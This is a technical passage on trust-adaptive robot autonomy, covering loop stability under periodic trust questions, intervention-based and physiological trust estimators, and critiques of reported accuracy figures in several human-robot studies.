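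For example, suppose trust is 0.02 below equilibrium when the operator answers. The robot lowers its autonomy by 0.2, which would eventually bring trust to 0.06 above equilibrium. Trust returns to equilibrium after about 17 seconds, so there is no overshoot if the next answer arrives by then. If it arrives after 30 seconds, trust is already 0.011 above equilibrium, and this swing is 57% as large as the last. With an interval of 42 seconds, the swings stay about the same size. With 45 seconds, each is 11% larger than the last, so the 45-second cap in Williams and colleagues' 2025 experiment would be slightly too long for this loop.

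The two limits are

no overshoot: h ≤ τ ln[(K + 1)/K]

swings die away: h < τ ln[(K + 1)/(K − 1)], for K > 1

Just beyond the second limit, the growth is slow enough to miss in a short test. At an interval of 45 seconds, a difference of 0.01 takes about 15 answers, or more than 11 minutes, to grow to 0.05. If the equilibrium is at medium autonomy, the robot then reaches the ends of its range and the growth stops. After that, the robot switches between no autonomy and full autonomy at every answer, while trust swings by only about 0.05 either side of equilibrium. The full swing is less than one point on a seven-point scale, so the operator would have to answer in steps smaller than one point for it to show clearly.

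A steeper rule needs more frequent answers:

| Loop gain K | No overshoot up to | Swings die away up to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 45 s | No limit |
| 1.5 | 31 s | 97 s |
| 3 | 17 s | 42 s |
| 6 | 9 s | 20 s |
| 12 | 5 s | 10 s |

At a gain of 3, the operator would have to answer more than 200 times an hour to prevent overshoot entirely, and more than 80 times an hour just to keep the system stable. Few operators would put up with this for long, so a robot that relies on questions alone probably needs a lower gain. The robot can ask fewer questions if it also estimates trust from the operator's behaviour, or if it asks only when the answer is likely to matter.

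As with a fixed delay, a gain below 1 is safe at any interval only if trust settles by itself. If trust accumulates, the multiplier becomes 1 − kh, where k = K/τ, and the swings grow once h exceeds 2/k. At a gain of 3, this limit is 40 seconds, close to the 42 seconds when trust settles by itself. At a gain of 0.9, it is 133 seconds, whereas there is no limit when trust settles by itself.

How an operator uses the scale also changes the loop gain. An operator who uses only the middle half of the scale halves the gain from 3 to 1.5, so the robot can wait up to 97 seconds between answers. One who moves two points where someone else would move one doubles the gain to 6 and cuts the limit to 20 seconds. A robot that asks every 30 seconds would settle with the first operator and oscillate with the second.

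With a threshold rule, no interval between self-reports is safe. In the earlier threshold example, if exact answers arrive every 30 seconds, the robot soon changes mode after every answer, and trust swings about 0.04 either side of the threshold. As with delay, shortening the interval only makes the handovers more frequent.

In practice, people rarely answer at exactly equal intervals. This does no harm in the running example if every interval is shorter than 42 seconds, because each one shrinks the difference. An occasional longer gap is also tolerable. A 60-second gap reverses the difference and makes it about 1.5 times as large, but a 15-second interval after it leaves only about an eighth of that. Several long gaps in a row are much worse, because each one enlarges the difference further.

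### Sampling as a delay of half the interval

*Data-driven analysis and control of continuous-time systems under aperiodic sampling* (2020) treats a held measurement as one with a changing delay. The delay is zero when a new measurement arrives and grows by one second every second until the next. With questions every h seconds, the delay averages h/2, but using that average as a constant delay in the delay-margin formula gives only an approximation.

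Treating the interval as a constant delay of half its length works well when the interval is short. With an answer every 5 seconds, a disturbance to the example loop shrinks by 63% in 13.0 seconds, compared with 12.9 seconds for a constant delay of 2.5 seconds. Trust changes so little between answers that it hardly matters whether the robot acts on values between 0 and 5 seconds old or always on values 2.5 seconds old.

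For longer intervals, the approximation makes the system look more stable than it is. At 30 seconds, it predicts that each swing will be in the opposite direction to the last and 24% as large, but the true figure is 57%. At 45 seconds, it predicts that each swing will be half as large as the last, but the swings actually grow. The example's delay margin of 40.5 seconds suggests that intervals of up to 81 seconds are safe, which is nearly twice the true limit.

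This is because, near the true limit, each full swing contains only two answers, one when trust is highest and one when it is lowest. After each answer, the robot applies the correction for that extreme until the next answer, even after trust has passed back through equilibrium. With a constant delay equal to the average age of the answers in use, the correction would weaken as trust came back, though somewhat late, so the robot would overcorrect for less time.

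At high gain the error is smaller but still serious. The true limit is close to 2τ/K, but the approximation gives πτ/K, which is 57% too long.

### A simulated search with updates only when needed

Asking people about their trust at fixed intervals wastes questions when trust is steady. Event-triggered sampling takes a new sample only when the old one has become too inaccurate. In *An Event-Triggered Framework for Trust-Mediated Human-Autonomy Interaction*, Williams, Chapman and Manzie (2024) simulated this in a loop with a commander and ten search robots.

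The robots look for ten survivors in a ring around a moving centre. The trade-off between a wide and a narrow ring is the same as in the 2025 experiment. The simulated commander judges performance mainly by the share of survivors found, with a small weight for how closely the robots stay together. Trust T then follows performance P:

T′ = 0.5(P − T)

This gives trust a time constant of 2 seconds. The commander asks for a ring with a radius of 1.5T, so the ring widens as trust rises.

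The loop has two samplers. One sends status updates from the robots to the commander, and the other sends the commander's chosen radius to the robots. Each sends a new value only when its error condition holds and a minimum time has passed since it last sent one. In each simulation, both samplers used the same minimum time. The missions started with trust near 0, at 0.5 or near 1.

With minimum intervals of 0.1 and 1 second, trust converged to the same equilibrium from all three starting points. As trust settled, the commander's sampler sent new values less often than a fixed timer would have. The robots' sampler kept sending values often because their search path kept changing. With a minimum interval of 20 seconds, trust did not reach the equilibrium.

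Trust changes too quickly in the simulation for the 20-second figure to be a guide for real operators. That figure is ten times the simulated time constant, equivalent to ten minutes in the running example. The 1-second interval is half the time constant, equivalent to 30 seconds in the example.

Williams and colleagues also proved that a loop of this kind returns to equilibrium from any starting point if both minimum intervals are short enough and several other conditions hold. They call these conditions conservative, so a loop that fails them may still be stable. They also say that the functions needed to check the conditions are difficult to find for all but the simplest systems, so the theorem doesn't give designers a ready-made maximum interval.

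The simulation sampled status updates and the commander's commands, and contained no questionnaires or trust estimator. Since the requested radius was always exactly 1.5 times trust, each command was as informative as a perfect answer about trust. A real operator's commands would be less exact. If a robot relied on operators to report changes in their trust, they would have to notice each change and decide that it was worth reporting.

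### When people choose to report

Dekarske and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of when people do this. They had 65 students direct a simulated robot arm on a space station. Each student chose a coloured block and a place on a rack, and the arm moved the block. The arm switched at random between two control programs. Gamma always put the block in the right place, and Echo put it in the wrong place half the time. The screen showed which program was running. Students could move a trust slider below the video whenever they liked, or not at all.

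Each student did ten trials of four grasps. A grasp lasted from when the gripper closed on one block until it closed on the next. The students rated their trust during 556 of the 2,061 grasps they watched, about one in four, and most often during the last grasp of a trial. On average, they lowered the slider by 15 points out of 100 when they rated Echo and raised it by 16 when they rated Gamma, with standard deviations of more than 30 points.

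To find out what determined the timing of a rating within a grasp, Dekarske and colleagues used survival analysis, a method for studying how long it takes until some event happens. Medical researchers use it for deaths, and here the event was the last rating during a grasp. The model is

rate of rating = λ₀ × exp(β₁ × success + β₂ × trust + η × placed)

The rate applies to people who have not yet given that rating. λ₀ is a base rate, *success* records whether the arm put the block in the right place, and *trust* is the person's rating. The last variable, *placed*, is 0 while the arm is moving the block and 1 once the block is on the rack.

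Placing the block had by far the largest effect. The estimate of η was 1.97 for the first three grasps of a trial and 2.34 for the last, so the rate of rating rose about sevenfold and tenfold, respectively, when the block reached the rack. The coefficient for trust was zero to two decimal places. The coefficient for success was 0.15 in the first three grasps, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and smaller in the last. So people mostly rated the robot when it had placed the block, whether or not it had done so correctly. A few anticipated the result and rated the robot earlier.

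The next grasp also acted as a deadline for rating the previous one. For the first three grasps, fewer ratings came in once the arm picked up another block, about ten seconds after placing the last. The fourth had no such deadline, and some people took longer to rate it.

The model explains when people moved the slider in the quarter of grasps they rated, but not why they left it alone in the rest. A failure might well make people more likely to give a rating, even if it does not affect how quickly they do so.

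A trust-gated robot therefore receives voluntary reports mostly after it has finished something, especially at breaks in the work, so the reports are not a random sample of the operator's trust over time. If a failure lowers trust briefly and the operator reports it straight away, the robot may keep using that low value while trust recovers, because nothing prompts another report. Averaging the reports would not remove this bias, since moments just after an outcome would still count too heavily.

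The reports may also be too far apart. A grasp early in a trial took roughly 20 seconds, so one rating in about four grasps means one about every 75 seconds, well beyond the 42 seconds that the running example can tolerate. The interval might also depend on the robot's autonomy. If a robot with less autonomy finishes fewer tasks, its operator has fewer chances to report that trust has recovered.

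An unmoved slider is also hard to interpret. The slider kept its position when the control program changed, so after a switch from Gamma to Echo, it could still show a student's trust in Gamma until the student moved it. A robot that treated this position as a current report would have based Echo's level of autonomy on the student's trust in Gamma.

After the experiment, one student mentioned moving the slider to see whether it affected the robot. It did not, but it would if the robot's autonomy depended on reported trust. An operator who found this out could then use the slider to set the robot's autonomy, whatever they thought of its work.

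## Interventions and reliance as evidence of trust

When an operator intervenes, they give the robot evidence about their trust without stopping to answer a question, and the robot can usually log the event without an extra sensor. An intervention can be a takeover, where the operator starts driving; an override, where they cancel one of the robot's decisions; or a correction, where they adjust what the robot is doing but leave it in charge. Reliance is the opposite of intervention, and an estimator can measure it as the share of time that the operator leaves the robot in charge.

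Using this behaviour as evidence assumes that trust guides it. The usual form of the assumption, given by Lee and See (2004) in *Trust in Automation*, is that people generally rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't. The simplest estimators therefore estimate high trust when the operator rarely intervenes or spends a large share of the time on automation. Some estimators for drivers use only a yes-or-no record of whether the driver is relying on the car. Others calculate how likely the operator's behaviour would be at each possible level of trust.

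### OPTIMo, an estimator from 2015

OPTIMo, which Xu and Dudek introduced in 2015, takes this probabilistic approach and updates its estimate every few seconds. In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, Xu (2016) tested it on data from 21 roboticists who supervised a simulated drone as it followed highways, forest paths and coastlines. They could override its steering by pushing a gamepad stick and return control by letting go. Every 5 to 10 seconds, they were prompted to press a button to report whether they had gained trust, lost trust or had no change. They also rated their trust after each session of about a minute.

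OPTIMo divides time into windows, typically 3 seconds long. Its inputs for each window are the drone's performance (based on how often its software failed to find a boundary), whether the operator steered, and whether there was an outside reason to steer, such as a new target. It also uses any button press or rating. The model never observes trust directly, so it treats trust as a hidden variable and stores a probability for each of 300 trust values between 0 and 1.

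Each update has two steps. The first shifts these probabilities according to performance, and spreads them out a little because people vary. For one participant, the fitted equation was

expected trust = previous trust − 0.0089 + 0.0153 × performance + 0.0029 × change in performance

When performance is at its maximum of 1, trust rises by 0.0064 per window. When performance drops to 0, trust falls by 0.0118 in the first window and by 0.0089 in each later window.

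The second step applies Bayes' rule, as Li and Zhang's estimator does, using the chance of the operator's behaviour at each trust value. For the same participant, the chance of an intervention was

S(131.2 − 157.1 × trust − 9,887 × change in trust + 83.8 × outside cause)

Here S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The outside cause is 1 if the target has just changed and 0 otherwise.

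The model weights the change in trust so heavily that a fall of 0.01 within one window raises the chance of an intervention as much as a level of trust 0.63 lower would. For this participant, an intervention is therefore mainly evidence that trust has just fallen, and much weaker evidence of its level. The model probably overstates how closely interventions follow trust, though. Its weights are so large that trust almost completely determines whether the participant intervenes, yet its predictions of whether they would intervene were correct in only 72% of windows in later sessions.

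The first equation also has no term that pulls trust back to a settling level, so trust in OPTIMo accumulates. With steady good performance, this participant's expected trust would climb from 0.5 to 1 in about four minutes. When trust accumulates, a low loop gain does not make every delay safe.

Xu fitted a separate model to each participant's first five sessions and used it to predict their ratings after the other five. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale with 3-second windows and 0.12 with session-long windows. Some of this error comes from the ratings, which are imprecise. Still, the autonomy rule in the running example goes from no autonomy to full autonomy over 0.1 of the trust scale, so an error of 0.16 could produce any level of autonomy. OPTIMo also used the button presses, so an estimator that used only interventions and performance might well do worse.

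### How long a count takes

Suppose an operator intervenes once every two minutes on average, and the interventions are independent of one another. The number in a window then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If the window contains N interventions on average, the relative error of the count is

√N / N = 1/√N

For an error of 25%, N has to be 16. At one every two minutes, 16 interventions take 32 minutes, and the data in the window are on average 16 minutes old. In general, for a rate r and a relative error ε,

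window = 1/(rε²), average age = 1/(2rε²)

Halving the error therefore makes the window four times as long.

| Average time between interventions | Window for 50% error | Window for 25% error | Window for 10% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 seconds | 1 min | 4 min | 25 min |
| 2 minutes | 8 min | 32 min | 3 h 20 min |
| 10 minutes | 40 min | 2 h 40 min | 16 h 40 min |

The first row is realistic for a fast task, since Xu's participants intervened about every 15 seconds. A robot that needs little help is more likely to be in the last row.

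The newest interventions affect the count at once, so an average age of 16 minutes differs from a pure delay of 16 minutes. But if trust has a time constant of 60 seconds, it can fall and recover several times within a 32-minute window and leave the count almost unchanged.

If the intervention rate falls in a straight line from one a minute at zero trust to none at full trust, one intervention every two minutes corresponds to a trust of 0.5. A 25% error in the count is then an error of 0.125 in trust, which is again more than the whole range of the example rule. To keep the resulting error in autonomy down to 0.1, the estimator would need 2,500 interventions, or about 83 hours of work.

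Real interventions often come in bursts, for instance while the robot is stuck in a doorway, which makes the count even less reliable. If they always came in groups of four, the estimator would need 16 groups to get the same 25% error. At the same overall rate, the window would grow from 32 minutes to more than two hours.

The share of time on automation is a noisier measurement than it looks. It has a value for every second, but the seconds within one spell of automatic driving are not separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a driver's spells of automatic driving average 8 minutes, the manual spells between them average 2 minutes, and both vary randomly in length. The true share is 80%, but a share measured over 32 minutes would typically be wrong by about 12 percentage points, because the window contains only about three spells of each kind.

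### One intervention after a long quiet spell

An estimator can update after each intervention instead of waiting for a reliable count. Suppose an operator intervenes once every ten minutes when their trust is high and once a minute when it is low. Each intervention then multiplies the odds of low trust by ten, and time without interventions gradually lowers them. Suppose also that high trust turns into low trust about once every 20 minutes. The estimator can then never be certain that trust is still high, and after a long period without interventions, the probability of low trust levels off at about 6%.

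One intervention raises it to 37%, and another immediately after raises it to 85%. In a 32-minute window, the same two interventions would raise the count from zero to two, which still looks like high trust. If the operator has been intervening every minute, one more intervention changes little by either method, because the estimator already predicted it.

Because the estimate responds this quickly, a single event can distort it. Even if the operator took over only to get a better view, the probability of low trust jumps to 37%, then takes nearly three minutes without another takeover to fall back to 10%. With a threshold rule, this could cause two needless handovers.

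How much a quiet spell is worth depends on what the robot was doing. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had students supervise a simulated robot arm that collected objects from shelves, sometimes with an obstacle in the way. They fitted a model with two hidden levels of trust to the behaviour of 33 students. These are the estimated probabilities that a student would take over while the robot was working by itself:

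| | High trust | Low trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy task (no obstacle) | 0 | 0.03 |
| Hard task (obstacle) | 0.06 | 0.57 |

In a hard task, a takeover is 9.5 times as likely when trust is low as when it is high. Leaving the robot alone is only about 2.2 times as likely when trust is high as when it is low, so it takes three hard tasks without a takeover to outweigh one takeover. An easy task without a takeover is almost no evidence of trust, since nearly everyone leaves the robot alone whatever they think of it. An estimator that gave every minute without a takeover the same weight would come to overestimate trust during easy work, and could raise the robot's autonomy just before the work got hard.

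### How autonomy changes the evidence

When the operator is already driving, there is nothing to override. If the estimator counts the lack of overrides as evidence of trust, it will soon give autonomy back to a robot that the operator may still distrust. If it counts all manual driving as evidence of distrust, it can keep the robot in manual mode after the operator has come to trust it. OPTIMo's equation would treat every window of manual steering as a new intervention unless the program marked the robot's own handover as an outside cause. The estimator could instead hold its last estimate, but then a robot that enters manual mode because of one low estimate cannot leave it.

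Operators have more occasions to intervene when a robot has more autonomy. Suppose a search robot makes four decisions a minute at high autonomy and one a minute at low autonomy. The operator's trust stays constant, and they override one decision in eight in both modes. Every eight minutes, a program counts the overrides since its last check. If there were more than two, it infers low trust and selects low autonomy for the next eight minutes. Otherwise it selects high autonomy.

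The operator overrides the robot an average of four times in eight minutes at high autonomy, so the program usually lowers the autonomy. At low autonomy the average is one, so the program usually raises it again. If the overrides are independent, the robot leaves high autonomy after 78% of checks and low autonomy after 93%. The robot keeps switching between the two modes because the program wrongly treats each change of mode as a change of trust.

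Holding the robot's autonomy fixed would stop this switching, just as it would stop an oscillation in which trust really rises and falls. Engineers who used only that test could easily conclude that their operator's trust was unstable. They would need a separate measurement, such as a few trust ratings in each mode, to find out that trust had not changed.

Dividing the number of overrides by the number of decisions would correct the mistake, because the operator overrides one decision in eight in both modes. But at low autonomy the operator overrides the robot only once every eight minutes, so estimating this rate to within 25% would take more than two hours of data. The decisions left to the robot at low autonomy are also likely to be the easy ones, which are the least informative about trust.

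Mangalindan and colleagues' robot loses evidence of trust in another way. When it asks for help, the operator takes control whatever their level of trust, so that takeover is not evidence of their trust. Under the computed policy, the robot never asks for help in an easy task, and asks in a hard one unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. Below that threshold, it therefore stops attempting hard tasks, where the operator's behaviour would show whether trust had recovered.

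The robot's trust estimate can still rise, because the model assumes that each request for help in a hard task has a 13% chance of turning low trust into high trust. Starting from a 0.1 probability of high trust and ignoring easy tasks, nine requests are enough to raise the estimate above 0.73. The robot would then go back to working alone, although nothing the operator did had shown whether trust was high or low. The standard error of the 13% figure is 17 percentage points, so trust might take far longer to recover or not recover at all.

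Software agents can lose evidence in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent Claude Code approved 97% of its requests for permission to carry out single actions but rejected 39% of its plans, so the refusal rate depends heavily on what the agent asks. In August 2026, Anthropic began to make auto mode the default. In this mode, an automated check replaces most permission requests. An estimator based on refusals would then lose most of its data, even if no user's trust had changed.

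One alternative is to estimate trust from the robot's successes and failures. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) calculates trust as α/(α + β). Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed, usually larger, amount to β. The model learns these amounts from ratings the person gives during training. In data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones, its typical error was 0.072.

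This method keeps working when the operator has no reason to intervene, as long as the robot is still doing something by itself. But the robot has to detect its own failures. In Xu's experiment, trust ratings were only weakly related to the drone's record of failing to find any boundary, and much more strongly related to interventions. A drone that followed the wrong boundary would not have recorded a failure, but its operator would have had good reason to intervene.

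### Other reasons to intervene

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. The average correlation between the two across people was quite low. This is a serious problem for using dependence to compare trust between operators. It matters less for a robot that tracks one operator's trust over time, since someone who intervenes a lot by habit might still intervene more when their trust falls.

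Some evidence links interventions to lower trust. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* reports a mean trust rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, of 6.2 after people had interrupted the robot and 7.4 after it had succeeded by itself. But interventions can also fail to reveal a change in trust. When Xu's participants repeated the same routes, their trust ratings differed significantly from the first time, while their rate of intervention did not.

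*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists task difficulty, the automation's accuracy and prior experience, along with trust, as influences on how much people depend on automation that is always present. A harder task can also lead people to intervene more because they are teaching the robot. Xu's drone learned from corrections, and one participant in a later experiment intervened mostly to train it on each new boundary. The winding coastline needed the most interventions.

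Workload can have a larger effect than trust. The participants in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* had to keep a cursor on a moving ball while they supervised the robot. They interrupted it in 9.5% of cases, compared with 17.3% in an earlier experiment without the second task. For hard tasks, the fitted probability of leaving the robot alone is

S(0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7)

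where engagement in the ball task also runs from 0 to 10. With trust at 7 and engagement at 8, the chance of an interruption is 13%. It rises to 33% if engagement drops to 5, and it would take a fall in trust from 7 to 1 to have the same effect. Only 11 people provided the data, so the exact weights are uncertain. Even so, an estimator that ignored the second task could easily mistake an operator with more time to watch for one who had lost trust. A later test with five people included a robot that used engagement as well as trust to decide when to ask for help.

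Risk can change an operator's behaviour even when their expectations of the robot stay the same. In Mangalindan and colleagues' task, a success by the robot earned 3 points, a failure lost 4 and an interruption scored 0. An operator who wants the most points should leave the robot alone if they think its chance of success is above 4/7, or 57%. If a failure lost 12 points, that threshold would be 80%. Such an operator, correctly judging that the robot succeeded in 75% of hard tasks, would leave it alone under the first scoring system and interrupt it every time under the second.

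The operator's own skill also affects how often they intervene. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* cites a finding by Lee and Moray that people are more likely to rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A beginner may leave a mediocre robot in charge because they would drive it worse by hand. As their driving improves, they may intervene more, even though their trust in the robot hasn't changed.

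### Experienced users of a coding agent

Field data on Claude Code show two measures of reliance moving in opposite directions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent carry out all its actions without approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

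As users gained experience, an estimator based on automatic approval would have raised its trust estimate, while one based on interruptions would have lowered it. Anthropic attributes the pattern to a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong.

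A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve everything automatically and at another when they don't. The rates would have to be about 21% with automatic approval and 1% without it for the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic approval goes from 20% to 40%. This treats the share of sessions as the share of turns. A gap that wide is possible, but something else probably contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks and know better when to step in.

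Users also interrupted for mixed reasons. Anthropic had its AI model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19% the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements, none of which implies distrust. Anthropic did not measure trust, so the data can't show whether trust rose with experience.

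Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A trust estimate based on interventions would have risen over this period. Trust may have grown, but users also have less to correct when an agent makes fewer mistakes.

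## Gaze and physiological signals

An operator may go ten minutes without intervening, but their eye movements and heartbeat can be measured the whole time. An estimator that uses such signals can update without a takeover or an answer from the operator. It can also keep working in manual mode, when there is nothing to override.

### Sampling rate and usable speed

A sensor's sampling rate is a poor guide to how soon it can reveal a change in trust. Green and Iqbal (2025), in *Using Physiological Measures, Gaze, and Facial Expressions to Model Human Trust*, recorded people's gaze 200 times a second and their skin conductance 4 times a second. Single readings meant little, so every 10 seconds they summarised both signals over the previous 30 seconds. Despite their different sampling rates, both sensors therefore produced values from data that were 15 seconds old on average. A questionnaire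 answer that a robot uses for 30 seconds is also 15 seconds old on average.

The body's responses add their own delay to trust estimates. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, is the quickest of the physiological signals. Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, describe two EEG responses, at about 200 and 300 milliseconds, that resemble those people show when they watch a machine make a mistake. Blood-oxygen imaging, which shines near-infrared light through the scalp to track the brain's blood supply, is much slower because the blood supply peaks several seconds after the brain activity that increases it. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* includes brain oxygenation among the signals used to estimate trust.

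| Signal | Response to an event | Analysis window | Main contaminants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze | About 0.2 s | 25–30 s | Other tasks, vehicle speed, position of displays |
| Pupil size | Starts within about 0.5 s, peaks after 1–2 s | About 10 s | Light, mental effort, liking |
| Skin conductance | Starts after 1–3 s, peaks a few seconds later | 1–30 s | Heat, movement, arousal, workload |
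| Heart rate | One to several seconds | 3–30 s | Movement, posture, breathing, workload |
| EEG | 0.2–0.3 s | 1–30 s | Blinks, eye movements, muscles, mains electricity |
| Blood-oxygen imaging | Peaks after 5–6 s | 10–20 s | Blood flow in the scalp, heartbeat, breathing, head movement |

The response times are typical textbook values, except the one for EEG. The windows come from experiments on trust, except the one for blood-oxygen imaging, which is roughly how long one response lasts. Measuring heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats, takes more data than measuring heart rate, and a standard recording lasts five minutes.

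Gaze-based trust estimates are limited by how often people look up. In *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (Morales-Alvarez, Marouf et al., 2021), 14 people rode in a real automated car on a test track while doing other tasks. They looked from the task to the road between 0.05 and 0.34 times a second, depending on the task and the speed. If glances come at random, an estimator needs 16 of them to measure their rate to within 25%, the same number as for interventions. At the observed rates, that takes between 47 seconds and more than five minutes, however fast the eye tracker is.

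### The 2018 EEG and skin-conductance classifier

Akash and colleagues wanted a trust sensor that could work in real time. They recorded EEG and skin conductance from 48 people and could use the data from 45. On each trial, a simulated car's obstacle sensor reported either an obstacle or a clear road. The participant chose "trust" or "distrust" and then saw whether that choice was correct.

The analysis covered the first 40 trials, split into one block in which the sensor was always right and another in which it was right half the time. Akash and colleagues labelled every recording from the reliable block as trust and every recording from the faulty block as distrust, whichever answer the participant gave. In a separate online test with more than 500 people, the average answers had followed this pattern.

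The classifier used one-second windows, each overlapping the next by half, taken between the sensor's report and the participant's answer. Each person provided about 129 windows, or a little over two seconds of data per trial. Since a skin-conductance response starts one to three seconds after its cause, much of the skin signal in these windows probably came from the previous trial.

Akash and colleagues calculated 149 features for each window, such as the mean frequency at one electrode or the correlation between two. For a general model, they chose the 12 features that worked best across 33 of the participants, 11 from EEG and one from skin conductance. For individual models, they chose features separately for each person and needed only about four.

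The general model classified 71.2% of windows correctly on average. The individual models averaged 78.6%, ranging from 62% to 100%. Judging by the error rates for the two classes, always predicting "distrust" would have been correct for between 55% and 60% of windows.

The general model recognised trust in only about 65% of the windows where it was present. Akash and colleagues consider these errors fairly harmless because their machine would respond to low trust by trying to raise it. A robot whose autonomy depends on trust would instead give up autonomy in about a third of the windows in which its operator trusted it.

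### Eight takeover requests in a simulator

Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, tried a similar idea with drivers. They had usable data from 59 students, who played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. Eight takeover requests were planned, for events such as a deer or roadworks ahead. For one group, all eight requests were correct. For another, four were false alarms. For a third, the car gave no request for four of the hazards. The drivers were prompted on screen every 25 seconds to rate their trust from 0 to 10.

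Average trust was 8.0 with correct requests, 7.7 with false alarms and 5.6 with misses. Because false alarms hardly lowered trust, Ayoub and colleagues left that group out of their model. They counted ratings of 5 or more as trust and lower ratings as distrust. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) points out that such a split is arbitrary. Here, a drop from 5 to 4 changed a driver's class even though a drop from 10 to 5 did not.

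The model used 17 features from the 25 seconds before each rating. They described heart rate, skin conductance, and how often, how long and how steadily the driver looked at each screen. The best method, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, reached an accuracy of 81.6% and an F1 score of 89.1%. F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of "trust" predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of actual trust ratings that the model found.

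Neither precision nor recall counts correctly recognised distrust. There were 1,745 trust ratings and 484 distrust ratings, so a program that always answered "trust" would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 78.3% and an F1 of 87.8%. The trained model scored only 1.3 points higher.

Ayoub and colleagues also tested the method with fewer trust ratings. Their precision and recall figures make it possible to work out how much distrust each version recognised:

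| Trust ratings | Distrust ratings | F1 of the model | F1 of always answering "trust" | Distrust recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 484 | 484 | 75.9% | 66.7% | 70% |
| 968 | 484 | 85.0% | 80.0% | 52% |
| 1,452 | 484 | 87.6% | 85.7% | 34% |
| 1,745 | 484 | 89.1% | 87.8% | 31% |

The version with the best F1 missed more than two-thirds of the distrust ratings. In a car that adjusts its autonomy to the driver's trust, that version would usually leave autonomy high after the driver had lost trust. The first version would be the better choice, although it has the lowest F1.

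### Results from 2025 and 2026

Green and Iqbal report the highest accuracy, 97.5% on a five-point trust scale. Thirty people did word searches while supervising a robot arm that made four sandwiches. For half of the people, the robot put an ingredient in the wrong place in each of the last two sandwiches. The best model used pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and gaze.

This figure probably owes a lot to how Green and Iqbal tested the model. Participants rated their trust once after each four-minute task, and that rating became the label for all 22 windows in the task. Neighbouring windows shared 20 of their 30 seconds. Green and Iqbal used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine. They do not describe keeping each person's windows in the same part. If the division was random, almost every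 test window overlapped a training window with the same label, and the model could score well by recognising the person and the task.

Skin temperature and skin conductance change slowly and differ between people, which would make it easy for a model to memorise individual cases. These two signals alone gave an accuracy of 92.5%. Logistic regression, a simpler method that is much less able to memorise cases, reached only 57% with all four signals. The labels also covered the time before the robot's mistake. In the early windows of the first failed task, participants had not yet seen the mistake, so a model could match those windows to the final rating only by using something other than their reaction to it.

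In *PPTP* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people took turns with a robot arm to stack blocks. The model estimated trust from three-second windows of heart and skin signals, shorter windows of muscle activity, and a camera-based measure of how stable the stack was. It was right 81.1% of the time with three levels of trust and 74.3% with seven. With three levels, the camera measure alone reached 73.1%, so adding the body signals raised accuracy by 8 percentage points.

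In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate EEG model for each of ten people and tested it on whole trials left out of the fitting. The participants supervised a simulated satellite surveillance system and rated their trust from 0 to 1 every 30 seconds. The models used EEG features calculated over two-second windows and pooled to match the 30-second ratings. The correlation between predicted and reported trust was 0.60 on average, and the typical error was 0.123, compared with 0.170 for a model that ignored earlier values.

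An error of 0.123 is still enough to move the example rule from no autonomy to full autonomy. A live system would probably have a larger error, because the estimate for each moment also used EEG from later in the trial. In one especially changeable trial, the person's rating moved by more than 0.2 on average between consecutive prompts. An estimate pooled over 30 seconds could miss much of a change that fast.

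Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, tested whether synchrony between EEG signals helps predict trust. Ten students watched a simulated robot arm place blocks and moved a trust slider whenever they liked. Bales and colleagues measured the strength of the signals and how closely those at different electrodes were synchronised, using windows of 0.4 seconds. Adding the synchrony measures reduced the prediction error for most participants. But the improvement was smallest for four of the five people whose ratings changed fastest, and tracking fast changes is the main reason for wanting a fast sensor.

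Blinks are a serious problem for EEG because they produce large, slow voltages over the front of the head. Bales and colleagues discarded all frequencies below 9.5 Hz for this reason. Qin and colleagues used software to remove artefacts and kept the low frequencies. Their models relied heavily on activity at 1 to 4 Hz over the front of the head, so if the software left traces of blinks, the models may partly have been measuring how people blinked.

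### What accuracy figures hide from a designer

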